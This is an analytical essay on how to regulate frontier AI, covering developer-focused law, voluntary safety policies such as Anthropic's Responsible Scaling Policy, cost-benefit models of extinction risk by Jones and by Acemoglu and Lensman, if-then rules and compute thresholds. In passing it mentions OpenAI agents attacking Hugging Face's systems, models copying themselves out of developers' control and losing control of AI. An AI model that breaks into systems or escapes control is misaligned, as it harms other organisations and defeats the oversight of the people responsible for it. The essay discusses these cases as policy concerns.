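Many existing and proposed AI laws apply to AI's use in particular settings, such as hiring, medicine and policing. Arbel and colleagues think that such laws are often appropriate but would leave large gaps, mainly because some risks come from the system itself. A powerful autonomous system that nobody can predict or understand is dangerous in a bank, in a laboratory, and while its developer is still building it, but a banking law covers only the first of these cases.

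There are also too many uses to police. People downloaded BERT, a language model, 38 million times in February 2024, and someone who runs a model on a home computer leaves almost no trace. During development, by contrast, officials can examine design decisions as people make them and require changes. Arbel and colleagues add that one general system of oversight would be cheaper than a separate law for every risk, and might also catch harms that nobody had foreseen.

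The argument is convincing for AI that acts on its own and for models that could help someone make a weapon. It is weaker for some of the other risks that Arbel and colleagues call inherent, such as discrimination and unemployment. Officials can observe discrimination most easily where employers or lenders make decisions about people, and it is hard to see what a developer could change in training to protect jobs. The hope of catching unforeseen harms also seems optimistic, because an inspector who doesn't know what to look for may miss them during development too.

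Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge that an action may be harmful only because of circumstances the developer can't see. For example, the skill used to write a company's internal newsletter can also be used to write propaganda. Rules for developers therefore can't replace laws about how AI is used, but they may be the only rules that would apply in time to a system that escapes control during a test.

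### Do companies restrain themselves?

Arbel and colleagues call self-regulation by AI developers "woefully inadequate" for risks to the whole of society, partly because voluntary programmes in other industries have tended to work as a supplement to mandatory rules. Self-regulation in AI research has had mixed results. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader effects of their work. According to an interview study that Kolt cites, this changed what researchers wrote in their papers but did not filter out harmful research. Kolt is more hopeful about guidance that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly issued on releasing language models. Some of these companies later followed parts of it, though it dealt mostly with immediate risks.

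The events of 2026 are a better test, because by then the companies had much more to lose. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks that it had published in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

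Anthropic's reason was very close to Kolt's argument. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's statement that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action from regulators.

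Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary, and issued four further versions between February and July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, since a public policy at least lets outsiders see when a company changes its mind. But if a company can withdraw a rule when competition makes it hard to keep, the rule gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

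There is good evidence that companies sometimes hold back models over safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies presumably gave up sales. Neither company in the invented example would have done so, which suggests that the example is too pessimistic about some real decisions. Managers may fear a scandal more than the example's figures assume, or they may care what happens to other people.

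These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back, but not that the public can rely on them to do so. A company that postpones a release can still run the model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It can also end the pause at any time. Most importantly, the caution of two leading companies does not bind the others, and one careless developer might be enough to cause extreme harm.

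Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these principles include placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and limiting how fast AI improves itself.

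Even if every company is careful, they might fail to coordinate when an accident happens. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond to one together. For example, the policies have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables the safeguards in a biology laboratory. In such an emergency, developers, cloud providers and governments might be discussing what to do for the first time.

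Mengesha traces this gap to the same incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby, or agrees in advance to slow down, bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit. It also loses room to bargain with regulators and rivals. One of Anthropic's provisions allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them. This may be reasonable for a single company, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one could loosen safeguards across the industry.

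Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. The idea draws on nuclear safety and public health, where organisations agree in advance on how to report and classify an incident. Nobody has tried it for AI. Mengesha thinks disclosing the plans could substantially improve coordination, even without a legal duty to carry them out. If so, a fairly mild law might fix part of the problem.

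### The case for relying on general law

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that new technologies rarely need new statutes because the general law of negligence, fraud, property and contract already covers them. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist and hits another vehicle, and no engineer can find the mistake that caused it. A court could hold the manufacturer strictly liable, presume carelessness if such accidents don't normally happen without it, or compare the car's safety record with those of human drivers and other automated systems. Judges have long experience of choosing between such approaches, and they decide after hearing the facts of an actual dispute.

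Legislators have to guess at the facts in advance, and Dickinson thinks they usually guess badly. Much of what they need to know is scattered among companies and users, and some of it is unknown until the technology is in use. They turn to the largest companies for advice, and those companies favour rules they can easily meet. In 2018, for instance, California's legislators rushed through a privacy law, using some wording from lobbyists, to head off a stricter ballot measure. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the law also gave people meaningful new rights.

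Statutes can also become outdated as technology changes. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers who broke into government systems. In 1996 it extended the Act to almost every computer connected to the internet. As computers became common in offices, the wording could be read broadly enough to cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021.

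Dickinson expects large companies to gain influence over the rules by presenting their existing practices as the proper standard for everyone, and recent events support this. GovAI notes that companies' own safety policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In October 2026, a bill drafted by Anthropic was leaked. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

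However, if legislators pass nothing, the companies' own policies remain the only rules written specifically for these risks, and the largest developers have even more control over those policies than they would have over a law. The danger of industry influence is at least as much a reason to seek advice outside the industry as a reason not to legislate. The history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't clearly favour inaction either. Much of the trouble came from vague wording, and Dickinson generally prefers broad standards to detailed rules. A legislator could equally conclude that a law about AI should be narrow and reviewed often.

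Dickinson's case is weakest where harm is irreversible. Dickinson argues that innovation should go ahead until it "demonstrably causes harm", and that the law should then hold the innovator accountable for any "compensable harm". This is sensible for a misleading website or most car crashes, because the victim can sue, the company can usually pay, and other companies learn from the case. Dickinson's examples of needless panic include the printing press, comic books and video games, and in each case people had plenty of time to correct a mistake. An engineered epidemic or a lasting loss of control might leave no time, and no payment could compensate the dead. The threat of damages also wouldn't deter a company enough if it could never pay them, as with Weil's uninsurable risks.

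Yet legislators don't know more just because the harm would be permanent. They might restrict the wrong systems, and delay can do permanent harm too. Dickinson observes that everyone blames officials who approve a harmful medicine, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if officials hadn't delayed a good one. An agency that licensed AI models would face similar pressure to be too cautious. This is a serious objection to a strict licensing law, but a much weaker one to a duty to report accidents and test results, because those reports would give legislators some of the knowledge they lack. Dickinson would reply that much of the relevant knowledge is too local and informal to put in a report. That is probably true of knowledge about how millions of people will use a model, but a developer can report that its agents have broken into another company's systems.

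## Can a law be justified when the probability of catastrophe is unknown?

Before they pass a law that costs companies more than a reporting duty would, legislators need some way to weigh the cost against the harm prevented. Governments commonly approve a rule if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For a rule against catastrophe, the test is:

reduction in probability × loss > cost

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

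At that value, a catastrophe that killed 100 million people would be a loss of $1 quadrillion. A law that cut the annual chance of it by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $100 billion a year. If it cut the chance by only 1 in 10 million, it would be worth $100 million a year. If the law cost $1 billion a year, its benefit would be 100 times its cost in the first case and a tenth of its cost in the second. The size of the cut depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of that risk the law would remove, and both are unknown.

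Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this ordinary kind of calculation already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations, have often made a more demanding argument, which implies that humanity should reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument and don't need to.

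Very large losses make the test too easy to pass. A law costing $10 million a year would need to cut the annual probability of catastrophe by just 1 in 100 million. Nobody could measure such a small effect, or be sure that the law wouldn't raise the risk by the same amount, for instance by driving research to a country with weaker rules. Legislators therefore need a plausible account of how a law would reduce the danger before they calculate its expected benefit.

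### Asking the experts

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the means were above 10%.

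Wording had a much bigger effect elsewhere in the survey. When the researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, it was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. People who had thought the matter through would not have given answers 69 years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more careful design in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts, some of them in AI. They made forecasts alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good reasoning, but the two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

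This eightfold difference between forecasters wouldn't change the verdict on a fairly cheap law. Even 0.38%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. If a law removed a hundredth of that risk, and each of eight billion lives were worth $10 million, the law would be worth nearly $40 billion a year. It would be a bigger problem if the forecasts had no real basis.

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three ways to support a probability works for extinction by AI. An insurer can count past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, but a forecaster's record can't show whether their judgment is reliable for very rare events.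 A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is 0.01% will look almost perfect for a long time, because the events hardly ever happen.

They add that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably reject the forecasts behind them. They want policies that would still be useful if the extreme risk turned out to be negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development because of these estimates. This is a good argument against precise calculations, such as a tax set to match a 3% risk, but it counts equally against opposing a law because the probability is tiny. A legislature that does nothing is also acting on a judgment about the risk, even if it never states a probability.

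Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check, and they have mostly been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd scored a further 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

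Todd's scoring weakens one reason for waiting, the belief that dangerous capabilities are probably a long way off. It also gives some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of extinction risk, since they came from the group that underestimated progress most. But it doesn't establish the right estimate, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and faster progress could bring better defences as well as greater dangers.

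### Acting on the worst case

Arbel and colleagues accept comparing costs and benefits, but think caution should count for more when nobody can assign probabilities. They point out that AI's future benefits are as uncertain as its dangers, so uncertainty isn't in itself a reason to leave AI unregulated. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has suggested turning the precautionary principle into an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters of unknown probability.

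The maximin rule compares the worst plausible outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe AI would bring society 100 units of benefit without regulation and 60 with it, while dangerous AI would do 1,000 units of harm without regulation and 200 with it. Maximin favours regulation because 200 units of harm is better than 1,000. An expected-value calculation favours regulation only if the chance that AI is dangerous exceeds about 5%, whereas maximin would favour it even if that chance were one in a billion.

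The rule is useful when the probability of catastrophe is unknown, but absurd when everyone knows it is tiny. Arbel and colleagues therefore apply it only to a "non-trivial" risk, and they cite the warnings of hundreds of AI experts as evidence that the risk is large enough. A sceptic can still deny that the risk is non-trivial, so legislators have to decide whether the danger is plausible, though they no longer need to say whether its probability is 1% or 10%.

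An obvious objection is that caution can also harm people, by delaying or preventing AI's benefits. Arbel and colleagues list earlier diagnosis of disease, better harvests and better prediction of natural disasters among the likely ones. They reply that regulation is not a ban, and that many of the gains bring losses too, as when automation creates both wealth and unemployment. They also think it can be right to give up even enormous gains to avoid extinction, since human life is already very valuable and people will go on inventing things without extremely capable AI. Unlike extinction, slow development can be reversed, because future generations could choose to speed it up.

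This last reply is the most persuasive, although it doesn't help people who die of a disease that AI would have cured. Arbel and colleagues would relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid or an exceptionally deadly pandemic. A critic could answer that by then it would be too late to develop the necessary AI. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, but don't think a small gain in readiness for uncertain threats justifies having no regulation.

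In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI question whether anyone can tell which policy has the worst possible outcome. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If democracies restrict their own research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue theirs. Winter and Bullock also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Yet they think it would be ridiculous to let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. Their example suggests that legislators should apply precaution to particular capabilities, because the same technology can be worth encouraging in one form and forbidding in another.

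### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to compare the benefits and dangers directly. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g each year, but also creates a probability δ each year that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to make expected welfare as large as possible:

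expected welfare = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

Here N is the population, u(c) is the utility each person gets from consumption, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Death counts as zero utility. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

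The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. The population and the discount rate cancel out. The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States today, Jones puts it at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and society should go ahead, but at 2% a year the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, but they are so close together that a legislature could not tell from any survey which was right.

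When the risk is 1%, the question becomes how long to continue. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the danger. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The number γ measures risk aversion, and a higher γ means each extra dollar adds less to the well-being of someone who is already rich. Society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

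If γ is 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. To raise it from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. Society would accept a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the value of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, society would stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2% chance of extinction.

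The difference is so large because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, an average American's utility today is 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. A gain of at most one sixth justifies little risk to everyone's life.

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, with all of the extinction risk at the start. The next table shows the largest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

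| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The columns with longer lives weaken the case for strict regulation. According to the model, cautious people who would refuse a 5% risk for money alone should accept a risk of more than 25% if AI also doubled their lifespan, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. When Jones gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and longer lives rises above 90%, even for a γ of 2 or 3.

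These results depend heavily on what the model leaves out. In Jones's formula, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction much worse. The model also assumes that society must adopt the AI now or never, although safety research during a delay might reduce the danger. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and corrected calculations from August 2025 show that some delay is best for certain parameter values. Finally, the model assumes that longer lives can come only from the same AI that might kill everyone. If safer, narrower systems could find the cures, there would be much less reason to risk extinction.

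### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway, and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. Spending reduces what people can consume now but raises their chance of being alive later. If s is the best share of national income (GDP) to spend, then:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

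Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. The extinction risk might be 1% over the next two decades. If the rest of a person's life is valued at $10 million, that is about 180 times annual consumption per person in the United States. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so this rough calculation supports spending almost 2% of GDP on safety each year.

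The full model gives a much higher figure. Its main case assumes that there is a 1% risk after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones gets this result with a γ of 2 and without counting future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic of Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

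Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% across the runs. In 65% of them it was worth spending at least 1%, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year. In 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

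The 8.1% is an average over 10 million runs, not a budget recommendation. In each run, the imaginary society knows exactly how large the risk is and how well the spending works, so it never wastes money on a hopeless programme. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so its best choice may differ from that average. Jones also picked the ranges for the inputs, so the frequencies partly depend on those ranges.

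The effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the probability of disaster. If spending in the main case were a fifth as effective, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing, even though the danger would be the same. A legislator who wanted to force companies to spend more on safety would therefore need evidence that safety research works. Jones mentions taxing the chips that AI companies use and giving the revenue to safety researchers, but doesn't analyse the idea.

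### Waiting when damage is irreversible

In Jones's growth model, caution depends on risk aversion. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a cautious conclusion without assuming risk aversion. The society in their model cares only about average results, but it still benefits from caution because it learns from experience and can't always undo its mistakes.

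They divide the economy into many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the damage in each sector that has adopted it grows with the technology's power, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would appear, the belief changes at the rate:

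dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in an earlier survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, they expect it after 20 years on average. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and to about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once:

gain from adopting now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with it

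Here η, which they set at one half, is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The loss includes the damage as well as the output that the old technology would have produced.

If damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year compared with 2% for the old one, the last sectors in the model should adopt it after about 40 years. Adoption should be very slow at first, reaching only about 3% of sectors after 20 years, and then speed up. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the model assumes that a more powerful technology also does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

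Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because others bear part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the possible harm. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until society has learned more.

The figure of forty years depends on the model's assumptions, so legislators shouldn't take it literally. The model assumes that both technologies start out equally good, so society gives up almost nothing at first by waiting. If AI already has a large advantage in some sector, society gives up much more by waiting there. When damage is small compared with the benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread faster. Most importantly, the model assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors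 adopt the technology. If regulators learn about the dangers mainly by watching people use AI, a long delay would also keep them ignorant. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise this and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

The model is also about controlling the use of a technology rather than its development, so slower adoption of this kind would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the idea can still apply to developers. Permission to train or release a more powerful AI model is more valuable to society if officials can revoke it, so officials have reason to be most careful about steps they can't reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download.

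### Rules that wait for the danger

If-then rules make it less important to agree on a probability in advance. Bengio and colleagues recommend them because legislators disagree about how fast AI will advance. For example, a law might require developers to secure a model against hackers working for a foreign state if the model can break into well-defended computers by itself. Legislators can vote for this rule whether they expect that ability next year or never. If it never appears, developers don't have to build the extra security, although someone still has to pay for the testing.

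A rule of this kind needs a detectable trigger. Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails a test may succeed under slightly different conditions or after further training. They therefore want large safety margins, so that the requirements apply before a model clearly reaches the dangerous level. A wider margin makes the rule safer but also more expensive, and it brings back some of the disagreement the rule was supposed to avoid.

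The requirement also has to be ready by the time a model reaches the threshold that triggers it. If time horizons double about every 3.6 months, as METR found, models could go from a quarter of a time-horizon threshold to the full threshold in just over seven months. A government could hardly hire experts, write standards and set up secure laboratories in that time. Bengio and colleagues want governments to build the capacity now to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. They would also put the burden of proof on developers, partly because officials may not gain enough expertise quickly.

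Until such laws exist, Bengio and colleagues ask companies to make their own if-then commitments, with independent scrutiny, and want regulators to use the best ones as a model for all companies. Anthropic's promise to pause was a commitment of this type, and the fact that the company abandoned it is a good reason to put the trigger in a statute.

Under Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", governments would prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing strict rules. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can predict its exact dangers and benefits. They also assume that AI's military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to build. If all this is true, a government that waits for certainty will act too late, but any detailed rules it writes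 now will probably be bad.

Their proposals are therefore mostly about information and staff. Companies would report on their models' risks and safeguards, and independent audits would follow. The law would protect employees who warned officials about dangers. Governments would test models, hire technical experts at competitive salaries and help companies protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock also support if-then rules and definitions that an agency can update. They think most of these measures would hardly burden companies. For instance, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

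The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure for a 5% chance of improving such an important transition. That trade passes a cost-benefit test if the possible improvement is big enough. If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme costing $1 billion a year would need to save an average of 100 lives a year to break even. With a 5% chance of working, it would need to save 2,000 a year if it worked.

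So much preparation might not be harmless, because officials with new powers may look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures give officials little they could abuse. They left a broad expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals because governments might use such powers against political enemies. This is sensible, but it means an agency might discover that a model is extremely dangerous and have no legal way to stop its developer from running it.

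The strategy also relies on having time to act after the warning. That is a reasonable hope for harms that grow gradually or first appear in milder forms, but less so for a loss of control, which might become irreversible before anyone outside the company knew about it. Winter and Bullock say that even people who favour stricter laws should support their proposals, because these are more likely to pass soon. But they oppose those stricter laws on the merits, and a legislature that has just created a reporting system may feel that it has done enough.

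### How much evidence is enough?

All these approaches leave legislators to decide how much evidence they need before they act. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce more of it. The 20 co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, as well as Dawn Song, who was one of Bengio's co-authors on the 2024 article. Several of the 20 also worked on an expert report for California's governor.

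Bommasani and colleagues want governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm from AI in use. They would also protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, since companies can otherwise close the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them. Where there is clear evidence of a possible risk, they would strengthen society's defences against it. They expect a law's supporters to show credible evidence of the danger, though not complete knowledge of it, and they acknowledge that people disagree about what evidence should count.

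Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about setting that standard too high. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they recall that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence. Both could always point to some remaining uncertainty, and they benefited from every year of further study.

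Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed. AI companies control much of it and choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened or can be readily measured than new or diffuse ones. Legislators who demanded strong evidence would therefore systematically neglect some risks, even if everyone were honest. For example, a legislator who insisted on published evidence would have had to ignore whatever Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

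The tobacco comparison has limits, because by the mid-1960s doctors had studied large numbers of smokers who had died of lung cancer, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Companies can have selfish reasons for demanding evidence and still be right that the evidence is thin. If legislators acted on every serious-sounding warning, they would pass many useless laws.

In practice, the two groups want much the same first step, which is for governments to gather evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 ways to do this, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They find that the United States, Britain, the EU and four other countries could all do more. Hardly any of these measures requires proof of an extreme risk, because they are meant to find out whether one exists.

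The evidence will probably still be incomplete when the reports come in, and if so, the disagreement will return. People who demand strong evidence will want another study, while those who fear irreversible harm will want to restrict the most dangerous systems in the meantime. A legislature can settle part of this disagreement in advance by specifying in the law which findings would trigger stricter rules and what happens if a company withholds the information needed to reach those findings.

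## Which developers and models should the law cover?

Even if a rule tightens when a model becomes dangerous, lawmakers still have to decide whose models officials should watch. Anderljung and colleagues want the law to cover models with dangerous capabilities, but developers learn about those capabilities mainly by testing a model they have already trained. A law that covered only models known to be dangerous couldn't require the tests that would reveal the danger. Because the law also has to apply during development, Anderljung and colleagues think developers should be able to tell in advance whether a planned model will be covered. At the planning stage, developers know how much data and computing power they will use, but not what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers therefore need a proxy, something that developers can measure early and that tends to accompany danger.

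In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues don't settle on a definition of the models to be covered. They mention a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as an example, and they disagreed about whether the definition should refer to danger. Some would have covered any project that aims at new and broad capabilities, so that officials wouldn't have to judge the danger first.

### Counting operations

Legislators in Europe and America chose training compute to determine which models the law covers. Heim and Koessler defend this choice in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute usually predict their training data better, models that predict better usually have more abilities, and models with more abilities can usually do more harm. Every step in this reasoning has exceptions, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

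A compute threshold has practical advantages. Developers calculate how much compute a training run will use before they start, because such expensive runs need planning. A company that rents out computers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The threshold is hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. It also spares universities and small companies, because cost rises with compute. In 2024, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run cost roughly $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run roughly $70 million.

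The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the 6.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

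6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data uses 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 in American laws. Its developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. These sizes are realistic. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and gets about 4 × 10^25.

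Neither threshold is known to mark a jump in risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill chose that number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Heim and Koessler reply that the threshold should only be an initial filter. America's environmental regulator similarly checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the risk in depth. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which expensive safeguards were needed. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because nobody may examine the dangerous model at all, whereas the harmless model's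 developer loses some time and money.

### What the count misses

Heim and Koessler counted only the compute used in pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns from data. They expected improvements made after that to be too small to let a model skip generations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, so the same model can be fairly weak or very capable depending on how much its user spends on an answer.

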